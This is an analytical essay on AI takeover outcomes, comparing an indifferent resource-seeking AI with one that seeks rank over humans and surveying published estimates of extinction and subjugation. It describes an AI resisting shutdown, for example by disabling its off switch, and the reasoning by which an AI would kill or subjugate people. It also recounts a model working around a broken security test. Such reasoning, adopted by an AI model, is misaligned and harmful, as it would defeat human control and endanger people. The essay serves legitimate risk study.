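# Extinction from indifference and subjugation from dominance as outcomes of AI takeover

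## Two motives for an AI takeover and the outcomes they might bring

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain effectively all power over the world against the wishes of the people who built them. Most research on takeovers concerns how likely one is and how to prevent it. Fewer researchers have asked what would happen to people afterwards, and the answer probably depends in part on why the AI sought power.

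A hypothetical AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can would take over because computers need energy and materials, and because people might switch it off. Another, which wants to rank above everyone else, would take over because dominance is its goal. After taking over, the pi calculator would have no further use for people, who occupy land and consume energy that could run more computers. The rank-seeker may have a reason to keep at least some people alive, since it needs others to rank above, unless artificial subordinates would serve just as well. So people might die out under the pi calculator and survive under the rank-seeker, but it is far from obvious that survival would be better.

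### Goals, indifference and rank

The pi calculator and the distinction behind it come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A *terminal goal* (Bostrom writes "final goal") is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something the agent wants only because it helps to get something else. Bostrom's everyday example is filing a tax return, which nearly everyone has reasons to do even though hardly anyone has an urge to. Here, a machine "wants" a result if it picks its actions according to whether they promote that result, even if it feels nothing.

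The pi calculator seeks power only as a means to its goal. It is *indifferent* to people, giving no weight to whether they live or how they fare. It might still harm them because, as Bostrom points out, humans might pose a threat to it and are certainly physical resources it could use.

The other system has a *rank motive*, a terminal goal of standing above other agents. This is narrower than wanting power. An AI that valued control over matter and energy for its own sake could be satisfied on a planet without people, but an AI with a rank motive needs other agents to stand above.

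Researchers who study human status distinguish two ways of holding rank. *Dominance* is rank held by force or threat, while *prestige* is rank that others grant freely, as younger hunters defer to a skilled older one. A ruler who wants prestige can't get it by force alone and might have some reason to treat people decently, whereas one who wants dominance doesn't need their goodwill. Most grim predictions about a rank-seeking AI assume that it wants dominance.

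### What "humans survive" can mean

*Extinction* means the death of every human being. *Subjugation* means that people survive under a power they cannot resist, leave or replace.

Humanity is extinct only if every human is dead. If an AI kept 10,000 people in an enclosure and killed the rest of the world's roughly eight billion people, humanity would still have survived. Survival also includes a world where nearly all eight billion live in comfort but have no say in anything important, and one where nearly all of them live in misery.

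Duration matters as well as the number of people. A colony that maintains a population of 10,000 for a million years adds up to ten billion person-years, more than everyone alive today lives in one year. If conditions in the colony are bad, it could contain more suffering than a brief period of misery for everyone.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss that survivors could suffer. Under *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Under *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties. Under *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. Well-fed people with no political voice would be disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated, while people in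 a labour camp would suffer all three losses.

Bales uses "domination" to mean the power a ruler has, whatever the ruler's reason for wanting it. An AI built to calculate pi would dominate people if it forced them to build its computers, even if it didn't care about rank. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) mentions both wiping people out and enslaving them as steps an AI might take to prevent later threats to its power. So the motive doesn't determine the outcome, though it may make one outcome more likely, and it changes what happens once people are no longer useful or dangerous.

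Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why nobody would survive, which takes much more than explaining how humans lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, which they consider compatible with human survival and even material prosperity. People live in many places under very different conditions, and some might adapt to a disaster that destroyed most institutions.

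### The charge of projecting primate psychology

For years, the idea of an AI that wants to rule over people came up in this debate mainly when sceptics accused worried people of wrongly assuming it. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Human despots, in his account, got their goals from natural selection acting on one species of primate. Pinker also assumed that AI progress was slow, which the following decade disproved, but his point about motives doesn't depend on that assumption.

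Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that people conflate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped individuals among our ancestors win social dominance. Other intelligent animals suggest that the link is weak. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. LeCun and Zador concluded that AI systems have no survival instinct or impulse to dominate because they never went through natural selection.

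By then, Steve Omohundro had already published the main reply. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their builders explicitly counteract them. The example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It resists being switched off because it could then play no more games. More hardware would let it play more or better chess, so it breaks into other machines and takes resources, without any wish to dominate anyone.

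Bostrom turned this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the argument against Pinker and LeCun in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Russell wrote that a machine will acquire self-preservation and power as subgoals of whatever objective engineers build in, even if they don't build in a desire for either.

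In a Facebook exchange with LeCun and Zador, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell gave a toy example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human interferes with probability *p*, the coffee arrives with probability 1 − *p* when the robot leaves the human alone and with probability 1 when it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the better plan for any *p* above zero, even though the example includes no hatred or love of power.

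Zador objected that attacking people is risky, since they retaliate and might build protector robots. An attack therefore makes sense for a robot only when this risk is smaller than the risk of being switched off. That is a fair point about real robots, though Russell replied that changing the assumptions doesn't refute the original result. Zador added that a truly omnipotent robot could instead put an impenetrable shield around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can ever switch off is also something to avoid. He was right, but people would die in the attack, whereas the shield would leave them alive and subjugated. After a complete takeover, both risks fall towards zero, so self-protection alone no longer determines whether people survive.

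Later work has strengthened parts of the reply and also narrowed it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in Markov decision processes (models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards), certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make the best policies tend towards power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what instrumentally rational agents would do if their desires were random, and found biases towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance, which are only part of what Bostrom claimed.

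Tarsney also imagines drawing an agent's final goals at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and finds some truth in the thesis. But in many situations, nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A possible takeover is such a situation, so the limits Tarsney finds matter less here than elsewhere.

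### The question the reply leaves open

Russell's side is right that an AI can be dangerous without wanting to dominate anyone. The argument for AI risk therefore doesn't require a wish to dominate, but this doesn't rule out that some AI will have one, or tell us what would follow if it did. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out a standard version of the case for worry and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent. The following year he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. He defined catastrophe as the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, which includes both mass death and comfortable captivity.

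Both camps treat intelligence and motivation as separate. Pinker's remark that being smart is different from wanting something is close to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, intelligence neither produces a desire for rank nor rules one out. Bostrom writes that an artificial mind "need not" care about the things social animals care about, but he allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motivations.

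LeCun's side of the exchange gives a reason to take the possibility seriously. He argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives, and that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no more reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived. A motive to hold rank would be a hardwired objective in his sense, and an AI system could never finish pursuing it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summed up LeCun and Zador's answer as being that people would be stupid to give AI systems explicit dominance instincts. That may be true, but it only covers motives that somebody puts in on purpose.

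Training could also produce motives by accident. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* that many training tasks involve gaining power, so training repeatedly rewards an AI for gaining it, and the AI may come to value power for its own sake. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that this looks just like the familiar instrumental drive. Gwern may well be right when it comes to predicting what an AI does on its way to power. But once it has power, an AI that wanted it only as a means can lose its reason for wanting it, unlike one that values power for its own sake. Turner's argument only partly explains why an AI would need people beneath it, because the AI he describes wants power rather than rank.

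How likely these outcomes are depends on how AI systems are selected. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding. Natural selection favours selfish and aggressive creatures, but breeders control reproduction and weed out dogs that bite. Boudry argues that developers and customers likewise favour friendly, cooperative AI. He grants that someone could breed an aggressive superintelligence, for instance by letting military robots fight for the right to reproduce.

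Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects the same market to produce the opposite result. He argues that competition among corporations and militaries will favour AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power.

Boudry's comparison holds only while people actually decide which systems get copied, and it weakens as AI takes over the design of its successors. Still, Hendrycks's argument leads mostly to indifferent systems like the pi calculator. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he and his co-authors call a trait selfish if it expands AI influence at human expense, and they say that an AI could have such traits without knowing what a human is. An AI like that has no interest in ranking above people. Competition of this kind would make indifferent systems more common, but a rank motive would require something further, such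 as human-like drives or contests for status among the AIs themselves.

### The hypothesis and three questions

The hypothesis is that a rank motive makes human survival more likely than indifference does, and makes lasting suffering worse. Survival might be more likely because an AI that seeks rank needs someone to outrank, and this need might outweigh the resources, delay and risk it accepts by keeping people alive. Lasting suffering might be worse because an AI that values having people beneath it has no reason to let them rise, and may have a reason to make them feel their position. If both claims are true, total suffering increases because more people are alive to suffer and each of them is worse off. The most extreme case is what researchers call an *s-risk*, a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far.

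A desire for dominance might not lead to subjugation, and indifference might not lead to extinction. An AI that seeks dominance might be satisfied with a handful of human subjects, or with none. It might also want admiration and treat its subjects well to get it. An indifferent AI might spare people because killing them is not worth the effort, or it might work them to death.

No one has observed an AI takeover, so the evidence has to come from thought experiments, from theories of human motivation, from history and from the behaviour of present AI systems. These differ a lot in how much they can prove, and comparing them at all requires putting the same questions to each:

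- Whom does the stronger party keep alive, if anyone?
- How many people does it keep, and for how long?
- In what condition do they live?

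## An AI that wants resources and does not care about people

An AI like the pi calculator has no wish to kill anyone, so people new to the idea often ask why it wouldn't leave them alone. Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers this question in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argues that an AI that gives no weight at all to people would kill everyone, because it has other uses for the things that keep them alive.

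Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks total extinction is fairly unlikely even after a takeover. But in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he agrees that everyone dies if AIs hold effectively all power, don't care about people and have no outside incentive to keep them alive. He doubts that all of those conditions would usually hold. Keeping people alive would take so few of such an AI's resources that a very weak reason might be enough for it to do so.

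### How indifference kills

Soares argues that plants and animals are a store of fuel, and that an AI that burned them could build everything else a little sooner. The AI could burn the biosphere and also surround the Sun with a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of solar collectors, which would leave Earth to freeze. So the usual objection, that the rest of the solar system holds far more energy than Earth's living things, doesn't give the AI a reason to spare them. An indifferent AI would have a reason to burn the biosphere as long as it holds more energy than it takes to extract.

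Ordinary industry might kill people well before that. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Soares, called it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a slower version in which nobody sets out to exterminate humanity. Robots become the main producers and consumers in the economy, and covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food on it. Pollution that is toxic to humans rises because it doesn't affect machines. The robots kill some violent protesters, but most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the end of farming. Critch and Tsimerman wrote this story to show that such a thing could happen, and they give no probability for it.

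These accounts assume that the AI keeps growing until it takes something people need. In principle, it could stop at a few gigawatts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that AI companies won't stop at a system like that. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Training on harder and harder problems also rewards persistence. Yudkowsky cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that took a security test in which the program it had to break into failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and made it print the answer.

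A test like this shows persistence on an assigned task, which is much weaker than wanting the whole output of the Sun. But fast industrial growth doesn't require every AI to be ambitious. Greenblatt points out that if several AIs share power, growth can be fast as long as some of them want it and the others neither stop them nor reach an agreement with them.

An AI might also kill people because they could build another superintelligence, which might threaten it. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them forever while they tried to evade it. This seems doubtful for a very powerful AI. Christiano guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion with less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on the post adds that even several superintelligent guards for each person would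 take few resources compared with feeding that person.

An AI that is still fighting for power might kill people to carry out threats meant to make governments back down, or because it has no other reliable way to make people harmless. Failed takeover attempts by earlier AIs could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would gain from releasing a pandemic. But an AI that temporarily needs human allies has a reason to avoid mass killing. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost none.

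Finally, people might survive for a time because they are useful. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, two AI systems win a global war with the help of human supporters. They give the survivors pleasant, entertaining lives to avoid further conflict, and many people fall in love with AI companions. Meanwhile, the systems build a fleet of robots that can run the economy without people. Once the robots are ready, the systems no longer need to treat people well, and they harvest the biosphere, people included, for fuel and building material.

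An AI might treat people badly even while they were useful to it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such people with chickens in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humanity has no cheaper way to make eggs, so farms keep hens in whatever conditions produce the most eggs for the money. Breeding has also given some modern meat chickens breasts so large that they can't walk. An AI that needed something from humans would have similar reasons to store them using as few resources as possible and breed them for output.

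Some economists' reasoning suggests that people could keep trading with the AI. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example of two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make them and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

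The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other country's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay, and their numbers collapsed. The horses that remain are mostly kept because some people like them. So trade protects people only if what they produce is worth more to the AI than what it could make from the same land, energy and matter. That seems very unlikely if the AI has advanced enough machines.

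### What it costs to keep people alive

The *upkeep cost* is the total burden on an AI of keeping people alive, including the resources it uses, the delays and the risks. Food and energy are a tiny part of it. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The AI would probably lose more through delay. The universe is expanding, so the later a probe sets off, the fewer galaxies it can reach. An AI that wants as much matter as possible therefore loses some whenever it pauses to build shelters for people or to avoid ruining the climate. Greenblatt expects keeping people alive to slow industrial growth by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under one billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach.

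Christiano had earlier guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He also expected a delay closer to a month than a year. For scale, he noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. A billionth is then about $100,000 a year, or roughly one or two salaries in a rich country, shared among everyone on Earth.

Neither of them derives these figures in detail, and the length of the delay depends on how fast an AI could build. But even if the estimates were too low by a factor of a thousand, the loss would still be around a millionth. Yudkowsky's own figure is also tiny. Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that left a gap in a Dyson sphere to keep Earth lit would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy.

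The resources an AI would need also depend on what "keeping people alive" means, and the options that are better for people tend to take more. Preserving Earth as a habitable planet would take the most, though Greenblatt still puts it below a billionth of the AI's resources. Moving people into shelters and then boiling the oceans would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would take the least, perhaps about a trillionth. An AI that cared only slightly about human survival might therefore choose a version of it that most people would dislike.

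### Greenblatt's estimate

Unusually, Greenblatt gives numbers for each step. He describes the result as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, so the numbers are most useful for seeing which assumptions matter. All of them are conditional on a takeover having already happened.

He begins with industrial growth. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares slightly or because someone else would reward it. He also thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is in a hurry. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so he concludes that there is about a 70 percent chance that the AI has a small motive and that it is enough.

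Greenblatt then assigns a 30 percent chance to a large motive, meaning one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. A motive that strong would probably overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15. This raises the product only to about 72 percent. Some AIs might also not want fast growth. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

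The AI might also want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so training could leave an AI with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific than the state of the people now alive. He gives it an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 percent chance of causing extinction.

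If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone.

The three extinction figures (15, 4 and 5 percent) add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points. Expected deaths therefore come to around 50 percent of everyone alive, or four billion people. This average combines worlds in which everyone dies with worlds in which almost everyone lives.

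Greenblatt's definitions affect the totals. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them into very different people without their informed consent, or uploads them against what they would want on reflection. Some of his "extinctions" might leave human bodies alive, which this report would count as subjugation. He also considers only extinctions within 300 years of the takeover, so a colony that died out after a thousand years would count as survival.

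Greenblatt's result depends far more on the 85 percent than on any other number in his estimate. A reader who replied to him accepted the general argument but could not put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" above 10–15 percent. The reader gave about 1 percent to preferences left over from training, 1 percent to deals with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5–10 percent to deals with aliens. If we replace the 85 percent in Greenblatt's first multiplication with 10–15 percent and leave the 20 percent unchanged, a small motive saves people only 8–12 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in his estimate.

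### Does caring a little mean spending a little?

Christiano thinks it is hard to be confident that an AI wouldn't care about people at all. Most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things that do them little good, such as preserving the environment or honouring gods that most of them don't believe in. An AI would have interacted with the civilisation that created it, and Christiano expects its preferences to be messy, as human ones are. He could see putting the chance that it cares a bit as low as 50 percent, but not 10 percent. He also notes that a weak preference could go against people. If the AI slightly dislikes them, it won't spare them just because doing so takes few resources.

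Yudkowsky argues that an AI that could easily spare Earth would not necessarily want to. He compares it to the businessman Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to Arnault's wealth, is about $77, but Arnault still won't send $77 to a stranger who asks for it. Yudkowsky says he uses the analogy only to refute the claim that an AI with no interest in humanity will leave Earth alone because the solar system is big. He argues separately that AIs will have no interest in humanity.

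In the online resources for chapter 5 of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares name two central points: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that having a few humanlike values is different from having all human values at a low weight. An AI could have something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature, and still place no value on free and happy people.

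Both sides talk about an AI that cares "a little", but the phrase can mean two things. In an example from the reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85 percent, an AI loses 1 unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 units for every star it can use. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much value as it gains from eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to avoid killing everyone.

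But eight million stars may not be enough. An AI could probably reach billions of galaxies, so a billionth of them is roughly one galaxy, with perhaps 100 billion stars. If sparing people meant giving up that many stars, this AI would have to give up 12,500 times as many as it is willing to. A trillionth is about 100 million stars, still more than twelve times too many. In either case, the AI would kill everyone, even though it prefers that people live and would give up more for their lives than any human government has ever spent on anything.

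Greenblatt means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a small *fraction* of whatever it has, however much that is. Such an AI would readily accept losing one billionth. People often behave like this. Someone who gives a hundredth of their income to an animal shelter will usually give more after a pay rise, and few people would murder a neighbour even if the reward were a galaxy. It is unclear whether AI systems will behave this way, though one that simply adds up the value of everything in the universe would not.

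So weak care saves people only if it takes the right form, and the 85 percent seems too high for this form alone, though Greenblatt's figure also includes rewards from other parties. The 10–15 percent seems too low for AIs trained largely on human writing, in which ordinary moral rules against killing appear constantly. One commenter on Soares's post suggests that such an AI might pick up a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. It would not want to create humans, but it would avoid harming those who already exist.

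### When the AI is in a hurry

Even an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources might refuse to wait a month. Greenblatt's low estimate of the AI's loss assumes that the AI is patient, so that a galaxy reached later is worth as much to it as one reached now. An impatient AI might discount the future, as investors commonly do when they treat money that arrives a year from now as worth about 5 percent less than money today. At that rate, the AI would lose about 0.4 percent of its total value from a month's delay, which is four million times as much as one billionth.

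This is a serious problem for the argument that an AI would give up little by sparing people, because the discount rate doesn't have to be high by human standards to make sparing them a large loss for the AI. Greenblatt replies that impatience also makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from a universe it can only use much later, and has more reason to accept a deal with humans now. That may reduce the number of impatient AIs that take over, but it gives little reason to expect that one that does take over would spare people.

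Competition can make even patient AIs hurry. If they all slowed down by two days, the group would lose almost nothing, but an AI that slowed down alone while its rivals raced for the same resources could lose a large part of its share. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. In such a conflict, an AI might take farmland or fuel from people just to keep a rival from getting ahead.

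Soares expects less of this competition, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage and end any fight over resources. Peace among AIs wouldn't necessarily help people either, since several AIs could agree to divide up the universe and leave humans out of the negotiations. But an agreement would remove the pressure to hurry, so AIs that care slightly about people are more likely to spare them if the AIs can cooperate with each other.

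Small priorities can also be neglected. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing aims that matter very little to them, even when those aims need few resources, because each one takes some attention to arrange. He thinks an AI could fail in the same way but probably wouldn't. An AI planning the industrial use of a planet would have to make some decision about the eight billion people on it.

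### Trade with someone else who cares

An AI that doesn't care about people at all might still keep them if another powerful agent would give it something in return. In the simplest version, the AI expects to meet alien civilisations one day, some of which might value humans, so it could keep people alive to trade. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store records of human brains and trade them to aliens. But he says most people who ask why an AI would kill them aren't asking about this, and he doesn't consider it important compared with losing the rest of the universe.

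Other versions don't require the two sides to meet. In *acausal trade*, each party predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction, as if they had made a deal. For example, Christiano suggests that a civilisation that kept control of its AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward those that treat the losers kindly. A real AI that had just taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, and might spare people in case it was. A related idea, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, is that an agent should help others because, if it does, agents elsewhere that reason the same way will probably help it.

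These ideas are hard to evaluate. Soares says evidential cooperation has looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has examined it closely. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about things like human survival, but he acknowledges that the AI would also have to care about such deals. His sceptical reader asks why aliens would trade for the survival of humans in particular, since they would have to be sad about the loss of humanity in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for.

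How people live would also depend on what the buyer wants. A buyer that cares about human wishes would pay for people to have good lives, while a collector would be satisfied with a zoo or with stored brain scans that nobody ever runs. Someone might even pay for people to be harmed. Greenblatt mentions that an AI could mistreat people as a threat against another agent who cares about them, and expects this to be worse than death for the victims. An indifferent AI could carry out that threat without getting anything from the suffering itself.

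### Slight care in a form people would hate

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect things to go well even if an AI spends a billionth of its resources on giving free people what they want, because the AI could interpret that goal in many ways. It might grant every wish within some energy budget, until someone wishes for the end of humanity. It might separate people so that they can't kill each other, then let most of them ruin their own minds with careless wishes. It might enforce the moral views of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Or it might put digital copies of everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, and the first person to master the system would become a permanent dictator.

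They offer these as examples, not predictions. They also think the AI's other preferences would distort any care it had. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they had the technology. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might first edit people into something it liked better. Soares says he wouldn't count such an "optimized facsimile" as survival.

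The argument is persuasive about an AI that cares about some idea of humanity. It is weaker about one that cares about the particular people who exist, since they can say they don't want it to edit them. An AI that respected their answer even modestly would avoid most of the outcomes on the list. But an AI could care about people without listening to them, and after a takeover nobody could make it listen.

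An AI could keep people alive in terrible conditions without wanting to outrank them. It could do so out of distorted kindness, because it needs their labour, or because someone pays it to. None of these gives it a reason to want people to feel inferior, and an AI that keeps people for their labour would lose its reason to keep them once machines could do the work more cheaply.

### What a rank motive has to beat

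The post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes the most hopeful view, that humanity will probably survive without ever regaining control. It argues that AIs would only need to value human welfare slightly, and that with advanced technology a good life would take relatively few resources. People might live comfortably, but this would still be subjugation as defined here. Soares doesn't claim to be highly confident that humanity gets no future at all, and allows that it might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

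The outcome of a takeover by an AI that only wants resources is therefore disputed. The chance that people survive is close to zero if the AI is strictly indifferent and nobody offers it anything in exchange for sparing them. For the wider range of AIs that might seek power as a means, with whatever stray preferences training has given them, Greenblatt's figure implies about a 75 percent chance that humanity survives. If it does, about 65 percent of people, or roughly five billion, would live.

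If he is right, a rank motive could raise the chance of survival by at most 25 percentage points, and it might make life much worse for billions of people who would have lived anyway. It could also reduce the number of survivors if the AI needed only a few people to rank above. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, almost nobody survives by default, so a goal that required living humans would make a much bigger difference. But they would question whether humans are the most efficient way to satisfy this goal, as they do with every other goal, since an AI that wants subordinates might prefer to build its own.

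## An AI that wants to outrank others

Suppose an AI has taken over the world and its only terminal goal is to outrank others. Training has left it with no kindness towards people, and nobody is offering it anything in return for sparing them. A real system would probably have several motives at once, but this simplified case is useful because any protection people get has to come from the AI's desire for rank.

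Developers are unlikely to build such a system on purpose, but they might produce something like it by accident, because training can turn a means into an end. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, describes a small neural network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes where the cheese was always in the top right. When experimenters moved the cheese, the network went past it towards the top-right corner. Kokotajlo suggests that people come to value their reputation among peers in a similar way, because a good reputation is correlated with what the brain rewards and what evolution favoured.

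Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance that stand-in goals would feature prominently in an AI able to do a research engineer's job, and two colleagues say 80 and 50 percent. The figures cover all such goals, including curiosity and a drive to pile up resources, so the chance of a desire for rank in particular must be a good deal lower. That desire seems most likely where training scores an AI against competitors, since doing well then means beating them. He also considers the possibility that AIs take their goals from science fiction, which has many machines that want to rule.

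### Three things rank could mean

Outranking others could mean having no one above you, having many below you, or having others acknowledge you as superior. A medieval king had roughly all three, so people have had little practice telling them apart. An AI could want any one of them without the others, and whether people survive depends on which one it wants.

An AI that only wants *no one above it* has succeeded as soon as the takeover is complete. Killing everyone would preserve that position and remove anyone who might later build a rival, which is one of the reasons for killing people that Soares gives in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Living people add nothing to the AI's position, so even a tiny risk of a future rival would favour extermination, unless the attempt to kill everyone was itself riskier.

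This AI may be more dangerous to people than the pi calculator. If a stronger AI existed, the pi calculator could still calculate many digits, but an AI that wants nobody above it would have failed completely. It therefore has more reason to make sure that people, who built the first superintelligence, can't build a stronger one. If it spared people, perhaps because guarding them was easy, it would want them powerless but would gain nothing from their suffering.

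If an AI wants to rank above as many others as possible, killing eight billion people would mean losing eight billion subordinates, so it would rather breed more. It would only need them to be alive and beneath it, so it would probably house them with as few resources as it could, the way an egg farm houses hens.

The AI might instead measure rank as the share of all agents that it outranks. In a world of 10,000 people and one AI, the AI outranks 99.99 percent of agents. With eight billion people, that share is less than a hundredth of a percentage point higher. So an AI that measures rank this way has a strong reason to keep some people alive, but almost no reason to keep everyone alive.

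An AI that wants to outrank people might also care how far below it they are. If it cares about the gap in ability, it can improve itself, which would probably widen the gap more than making people less intelligent, since their ability can only fall so far. If it cares about the gap in comfort or freedom, it gains directly from making people's lives worse.

An AI that wants others to *acknowledge it as superior* needs minds that can understand what it is, compare it with themselves and conclude that it ranks above them. Dead or comatose people can't do this, so the AI couldn't store its subordinates unconscious, as an AI that cares only about their number could. It would also care about what goes on in their minds, which could make their lives better or worse, depending on the kind of acknowledgement it wants.

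### When humans are the ones it keeps

An AI that wants to outrank others doesn't necessarily need human subordinates. A *substitute subordinate* is any being that could fill the lower rank in place of a human, such as an AI copy or an engineered creature. The possibility of such substitutes is the main reason to doubt that an AI would keep people alive in order to outrank them.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discuss a similar problem with an AI that loves symmetry. Such an AI might not keep human bodies, even though they are fairly symmetrical, because it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if humans scored very highly on some odd idea of symmetry that it had, the people now alive wouldn't be the best possible humans. The AI could do better by cloning the most symmetrical person over and over, or by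 engineering improved humans. An AI that loves subordination could likewise clone the most deferential person alive, or design someone more deferential.

We can state the condition for keeping humans exactly. Let *H* be the rank value that the AI gets from one human subordinate and *h* the upkeep cost of that human. Let *S* and *s* be the same two quantities for a substitute. An AI that wants as much rank as possible from limited resources will spend them on whichever gives more rank per unit of upkeep, so it keeps humans only if

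*H*/*h* ≥ *S*/*s*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The AI has 1,000,000 units of upkeep to spend. A human takes 100 units and a made-to-order mind takes 1, so it can keep either 10,000 humans or 1,000,000 made minds. If each made mind has a rank value of 1, the outcome depends on how much a human counts for:

| Rank value of one human | Total from 10,000 humans | Total from 1,000,000 made minds | What the AI keeps |
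| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Made minds |
| 50 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | Made minds |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Either |
| 150 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 | Humans |

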